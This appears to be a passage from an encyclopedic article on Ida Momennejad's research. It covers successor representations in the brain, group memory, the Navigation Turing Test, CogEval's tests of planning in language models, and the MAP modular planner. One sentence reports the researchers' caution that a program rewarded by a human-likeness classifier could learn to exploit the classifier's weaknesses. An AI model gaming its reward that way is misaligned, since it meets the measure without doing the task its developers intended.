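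Momennejad and Howard (2018), in *Predicting the Future with Multi-scale Successor Representations*, proposed storing predictions at many scales. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two entries in the example become 0.729 and 0.225, so comparing scales distinguishes the cases. They showed that the way the entries change with scale is enough to recover the order of future states and the distance to a goal. The set of predictions is a Laplace transform of the future, which describes a sequence by how much of it remains at different rates of fading. An approximate inverse recovers the sequence using only weighted sums, which networks of nerve cells could plausibly compute.

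This preprint dates from the Columbia period and lists Momennejad there. It appeared in October 2018, seven months before the post began according to Jacobs, so there may have been an earlier affiliation. The first version of the main imaging study of the idea, a 2019 preprint with the neuroscientist Iva Brunec, also dates from Columbia. The revaluation and replay experiments are Princeton work.

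Researchers had already linked the successor representation to the hippocampus. In 2017 Kimberly Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman argued that place cells, which O'Keefe and Dostrovsky had found, encode a predictive map. On their account, a cell fires according to how soon and how often the animal is likely to reach a place. This explains why, when a rat always runs along a track in one direction, a cell's firing area tends to stretch backwards, so that the cell begins to fire before the rat arrives.

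In a study published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2022, Brunec and Momennejad scanned people as they followed long, realistic routes in virtual reality. They compared the activity pattern at each point with a weighted sum of the patterns at the points that followed, using short and long horizons. The posterior hippocampus, towards the back of the head, had the shortest horizons and the anterior prefrontal cortex the longest. The anterior hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, were in between. Momennejad connects this gradient to the Berlin papers on delayed intentions, which also involved the anterior prefrontal cortex. The connection is loose, since those experiments did not measure how far ahead a region predicts. The gradient might also reflect differences in how quickly activity changes in each region. Slowly changing signals make nearby moments look alike,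 so a region with slower activity could appear to predict further ahead without storing any predictions.

Later imaging studies avoided part of this problem by testing how people's brains respond when a cue replaces the full sequence. In *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex and hippocampus* (2023), people learned a sequence of dots in different positions. When one dot from the sequence then appeared alone, activity resembled the response to the later positions and not the earlier ones, as the successor representation predicts. Tarder-Stoll, Baldassano and Aly (2024), in *The brain hierarchically represents the past and future during multistep anticipation*, had people anticipate places several steps ahead in learned sequences. The hippocampus contained graded information about both upcoming places and places further back in the sequence.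 A purely forward-looking successor representation doesn't explain the information about earlier places. In some visual regions, more anterior parts again represented places further ahead and further back.

### Memory in groups

For a 2016 paper in *PNAS* on shared memory, Momennejad, Alin Coman and two colleagues put people into fourteen groups of ten. Members all studied the same material and recalled it alone. They then discussed it by computer, with one partner at a time, and recalled it alone again. Their memories became more similar when the conversations connected the whole group than when most conversations stayed within one half or the other. Talking about a detail strengthens the memory of it and makes related, unmentioned details harder to recall, and both effects spread from one conversation to the next.

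In a 2019 paper in *Nature Communications*, Momennejad, Ajua Duker and Coman varied the order of the conversations. Memories converged more when people who linked different clusters talked first, before each cluster had settled on its own version. Early conversations across clusters carried more varied information, which later conversations could spread. The study tested small groups recalling laboratory material, so it is uncertain how well the finding applies to the shared memories of a town or country.

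Momennejad and the group around Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer later found that artificial learners could discover more when they shared experience mostly within small groups, with occasional visits between groups, than when they were all connected all the time. In 2024 they reported a similar advantage in groups of large language models playing a game in which they combined items to invent new ones.

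## Cognitive maps and planning in machines: Microsoft Research

At Princeton, Momennejad had changed the rewards or the links in a task to find out what people had stored about it. At Microsoft, Momennejad studied similar questions about machines. A program can succeed at a task but fail when the task changes slightly. It can also succeed without doing the task as a person would, and this was the subject of Momennejad's early work at Microsoft with Katja Hofmann's group.

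### Moving like a person

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues replaced the conversation with movement in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021). Momennejad was one of five joint first authors. Players of a Ninja Theory video game had to cross a map of about 500 by 320 metres to reach a target in one of 16 places. Two programs learned the same task by reinforcement learning. The simpler one received little more than its own position and the direction and distance of the target. The hybrid also received a coarse image of how far away things were. Both reached the target reliably, so any difference from people was in how they got there.

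Sixty Microsoft employees, in two groups of 30, watched ten pairs of videos and chose the video in each pair that was more likely to show a human player. Six of the pairs included a real human player, whom the judges picked 84% of the time against the hybrid and 77% of the time against the simpler program. In the other four pairs, they compared the two programs and usually found the hybrid more human. These results are hard to reconcile, since the judges also told the hybrid apart from a real human more often. The seven-point gap was barely statistically significant, and everyone in a group saw the same six pairs, so a few unusual videos could have caused it.

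Because human judges are slow and expensive, the researchers also trained six classifiers to judge whether a player was human, building on William de Cothi's comparison of humans, rats and simulated learners. The best two used only the player's position and were right 85% of the time. None could reliably reproduce people's judgments about which of two programs looked more human, so a developer couldn't rely on them to measure gradual improvement. Devlin and colleagues also advised against using the classifiers as a reward in training, because a program could learn to exploit their weaknesses.

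*Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) used over 100,000 games of *Bleeding Edge* to measure how much players fight or flee, explore or exploit what they know, and play alone or with others. An AI agent trained to imitate humans varied less than they did on the first two measures and mostly played alone.

### CogEval

In March 2023 a group of Microsoft researchers argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, was an early form of general intelligence. Much of their evidence consisted of impressive examples. Six months later, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, objected that most claims about the cognitive abilities of language models rested on anecdotes, and that many ignored the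 possibility that a model had met the test questions in training. CogEval is their alternative, a procedure that researchers can apply to any cognitive ability:

1. Define the ability. Here it was planning with a cognitive map.
2. Turn it into tasks that researchers have already used to measure the ability in people or animals. The original human experiments used pictures and videos, so the text versions were unlikely to be in the training data.
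3. Vary the structure of the problem. The researchers used six graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. They included the two chains from the 2017 revaluation experiments, a small tree, and a longer pair of chains with some chance in where each step led. The other three were community graphs, in which the points form dense clusters with few links between them.
4. Vary the subject and the question. The points could be rooms, people or objects. The 15 kinds of question included finding the best reward or the shortest route, adapting to changed rewards or links, using a shortcut and taking a detour.
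5. Repeat each test at three temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and the researchers used 0, 0.5 and 1. They ran every combination 30 times on OpenAI's models and once on the others.
6. Test statistically which of these factors affect the score.

The eight models named in the abstract were OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and davinci-003, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 1, a model from Cohere, LLaMA-13B and Alpaca-7B. The results also include Pythia-20B.

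One prompt presents the two chains as rooms reached from a lobby. Room 1 leads through room 3 to a chest with 10 dollars, and room 2 leads through room 4 to a chest with 50 dollars. The model must choose the room from the lobby that leads to the most money. A follow-up prompt swaps the chests that rooms 3 and 4 lead to, which changes the right answer from room 2 to room 1.

The table gives the average scores for some of the tasks, where 1 means that every answer was right.

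| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step route | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Two-step route | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Three-step route | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Changed rewards | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Changed links | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

Scores depended on the model, the graph, the subject matter and the question, but temperature made no significant difference. Subject matter affected scores even though finding a route through a set of rooms and finding a chain of acquaintances can be the same problem. In people, a gap between scores on changed rewards and changed links was evidence of stored predictions, but the small gap in the models' scores is not, because the models were given the whole description.

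The community graphs produced the worst failures. When GPT-4 was asked for the shortest route to a point in a neighbouring cluster, it failed all 30 times at temperature 0 and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the higher temperatures. Models used links that were not in the description, gave long routes between points that were directly connected, and went round in loops. They often did worse on a graph with 15 points than on one with 16 points and more links between clusters, so size was not the only problem. Telling GPT-4 to use a standard search method helped within a cluster but hardly at all between clusters.

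Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had no planning ability of their own, possibly because they did not understand cognitive maps. They suggested that the models solved the easier tasks by retrieving routes given in the prompt and changing a step. The version of the paper on Microsoft's website is subtitled "No Emergent Planning".

The evidence that the models plan badly is much stronger than the evidence that they lack a cognitive map. They could usually list correctly which points were connected, so they may have had the information they needed and failed to search it. A wrong route could result from either problem. Momennejad and colleagues also deliberately did not compare the models with people, many of whom would probably struggle to find their way through 15 rooms from a paragraph of text. In a result that pointed to later work, adding a prompt to reason step by step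 raised GPT-4's score on ordinary shortcuts from 0.56 to 1.00.

### What later models can do

Developers soon began to train models to reason at length before answering. In September 2024 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model of this kind, on Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle with misleading names for every action. The model solved 52.8% of the problems, while GPT-4 had solved less than 1%. In a preliminary test by Nasir (2024), the full o1 scored 67.84% on *GameTraversalBenchmark*, where a model has to find its way across the map of a two-dimensional game. Training specifically on maps also helped. In *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024), models that learned to write out a map of a grid before moving could plan in larger grids than any they had trained on. No model in that study could do this from a few examples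 in the prompt alone.

Several generations of models have followed o1, so CogEval's 2023 scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Researchers have since looked inside language models to test the separate claim that they lack cognitive maps.

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) did this with 11 models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Cohen was one of Momennejad's mentors at Princeton. The researchers gave each model two relationships among three people or things, for example that Alice's daughter is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol. They then asked about a relationship they had not stated, such as Alice's to Carol. Models with more than about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) could usually answer, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

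The researchers then replaced a model's internal activity for "Beth" with its activity for "Eve" from a prompt about another family. The model now treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It therefore represented the family's structure separately from the names, which is much of what psychologists mean by a cognitive map. Qin and colleagues could also alter stored information so that a model answered as if it had been given a different prompt.

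This is good evidence against the broad claim that language models have no cognitive maps. It doesn't show that they could plan a route through a large one, because three family members are far fewer than the 15 points in a CogEval graph. Qin and colleagues also found that models mainly stored relationships in pairs and joined them only when a question required it, which resembles model-based learning more than the successor representation. This may also explain CogEval's odd combination of results, since a model that stores pairs can list every link correctly and still go wrong when it has to join many of them.

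### A planner with separate parts

Momennejad's own response to CogEval was to build a system around the language model. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, had noticed that models could do many parts of planning separately. A model that proposed an impossible move could often say that the move was impossible when asked about it directly. Their system, the Modular Agentic Planner or MAP, gives each part of the job to a separate copy of GPT-4 with its own instructions and usually two or three examples:

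1. The TaskDecomposer looks at the starting position and the goal and sets an intermediate goal.
2. The Actor proposes two possible moves.
3. The Monitor checks them against the rules. If a move is illegal, it sends back an explanation and the Actor tries again.
4. The Predictor works out the position that each legal move would lead to. The Actor, Monitor and Predictor then repeat the process from there, which gives four possible positions two moves ahead.
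5. The Evaluator estimates how many moves each of these positions is from the goal, and the system takes the first move towards the best one.
6. The Orchestrator checks whether the system has reached the intermediate or final goal. If not, the search starts again from the new position.

The main test was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. GPT-4's training data certainly included descriptions of this puzzle, so the researchers disguised it as a task of moving numbers between three lists. They used 24 starting positions with three discs. They also tried four discs, though the examples in the prompts had only three.

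| Method | Three discs: solved | Three discs: illegal moves | Four discs: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 11% | 30% | 2% |
| GPT-4 with two worked examples | 46% | 12% | 1% |
| GPT-4 with examples reasoned step by step | 42% | 22% | 5% |
| MAP | 74% | 0% | 24% |
| MAP without the TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% | Not tested |
| MAP without search | 32% | 0% | Not tested |
| MAP without the Monitor | 27% | 31% | Not tested |

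These figures come from the preprint of the paper, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. In a Microsoft talk, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, Momennejad describes the result as a rise from 11% to 74%. But MAP had worked examples, and its TaskDecomposer also had a description of a good strategy for the puzzle. Given both, GPT-4 reached 50% by reasoning step by step, so 50% is a fairer baseline than 11%. MAP also called GPT-4 more than 40 times per problem, while simple prompting needs one call.

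MAP did well on one of CogEval's hardest graphs too. It found 95% of the four-step routes, compared with 20% for GPT-4 alone and 50% for the best alternative. But it did no better than GPT-4 prompted with examples (48% against 54%) on problems where the rewards changed, a kind of problem Momennejad had first studied in people.

Removing any of the three parts lowered the score, and removing the Monitor lowered it most. Without the Monitor or without search, MAP did worse than GPT-4 given two worked examples, so splitting up the work evidently doesn't help by itself.

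Mondal and colleagues linked the Monitor module to the anterior cingulate cortex, which responds when possible actions conflict, and the Predictor and Evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex. They linked the TaskDecomposer and Orchestrator to the anterior prefrontal cortex, the main region studied in the Berlin experiments.

The gains probably don't depend on this likeness. Computer scientists have used search and intermediate goals since the 1950s, and the Actor and Evaluator resemble parts of standard reinforcement learning systems. Mondal and colleagues say they added the Monitor because language models break rules. On the CogEval routes, MAP reached its 95% without search, intermediate goals or a separate Predictor, so it relied mostly on proposing steps and checking them.

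There is some evidence that the division of labour helps. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method that combines several of MAP's roles, solved only 6% of the three-disc problems, even with prompts like MAP's. But it also lacked intermediate goals and a Monitor that sends corrections back, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of copying the brain. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant got far with checking alone, using a system that wasn't modelled on the brain. For each move of a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, they called a small model several times and chose the answer by vote. The system completed more than a million moves without an error, but the researchers had supplied the strategy, so it was carrying out a plan rather than finding one.

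### Reusable parts of reasoning

MAP's designers chose its parts, and Momennejad next asked whether an ordinary language model learns parts of its own. In a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Oliver Eberle, Momennejad and colleagues argued that researchers measure how well models perform but seldom find out which algorithms the models use. They proposed looking for algorithmic primitives and the ways a model combines them. These primitives are small operations that the model reuses in different problems, such as finding the nearest point, calculating a distance or checking an answer.

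*Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), by Samuel Lippl, Momennejad and others, put this into practice. The researchers grouped similar patterns of internal activity and looked at what the model was writing when each pattern occurred. From these groups they calculated vectors, lists of numbers that they could add to the model's activity while it worked. Adding a vector made the corresponding operation more likely, and the researchers could also combine vectors by adding or subtracting them. A version of Microsoft's Phi-4 model with extra training in reasoning checked its answers more systematically than the ordinary version. Adding the relevant vectors to the ordinary version made it behave more like the one with extra training.

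This is stronger evidence than CogEval could offer about what happens inside a model, because the researchers changed its activity and observed the effect. But the labels are still interpretations. A vector that makes a model check its work more often may influence many processes, and the result doesn't show that most of the model's reasoning consists of a small set of such operations.

Momennejad and Raileanu turned the idea into a general theory in their 2026 preprint. They start with a finite set of primitives $P$ and a set $C$ of ways to combine them, such as putting them in sequence, repeating or branching. The closure $\mathcal{L}(P, C)$ is everything that can be built from $P$ by applying the operations in $C$ any number of times. The number of possibilities grows quickly even for simple sequences, since ten primitives give a million different sequences of six steps. They define open-endedness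 as the capacity to search this space for solutions to problems unlike those in training, and contrast it with systems that collect whole skills and reuse them in similar situations.

They also propose a new training objective, next primitive prediction. Language models ordinarily learn to predict the next piece of text. Under this objective, a model would instead learn to predict the next operation in a solution, with pressure to keep the set of operations small and reusable. They illustrate the framework with cases from physics, evolution and neuroscience, but a real test would require training a model this way.

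An unlimited closure is easy to get. A single type of logic gate, wired together often enough, can compute any logical function, but that doesn't make a collection of gates intelligent. Finding a useful combination among an enormous number of useless ones is difficult. The theory therefore depends heavily on the learned rules for combining primitives, which are also its least tested part.

The framework reflects a recurring view in Momennejad's work at Microsoft that general intelligence is better understood as a set of reusable components than as one all-purpose system. The CogEval paper suggested that scale may be an expensive shortcut to abilities that smaller, better-designed models could also have. The MAP paper contrasted "a single, monolithic system" with specialised functions that work together.

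The progress of general-purpose models is the best reason to doubt this view. On Mystery Blocksworld, MAP raised GPT-4's score to 27.4%, but o1-preview scored 52.8% without a separate Monitor or Evaluator. Because o1-preview was a newer and stronger model, the comparison is not a fair test of MAP's design, but it shows that training can supply much of what MAP's designers added by hand. In 2025 general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have advanced a long way since. Richard Sutton, whose Dyna algorithms inspired the replay experiments, argued in 2019 that general methods with more computing power usually overtake AI systems built on researchers' ideas about how thinking works.

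This record is a serious objection to the claim that designers should specify the components, but a weaker one to the claim that intelligence consists of components, because a single network could learn them in training. The experiments by Lippl and by Qin suggest that language models learn such components to some extent. Next primitive prediction would be worth adopting if its models handled unfamiliar problems better than models trained in the ordinary way with the same amount of compute.
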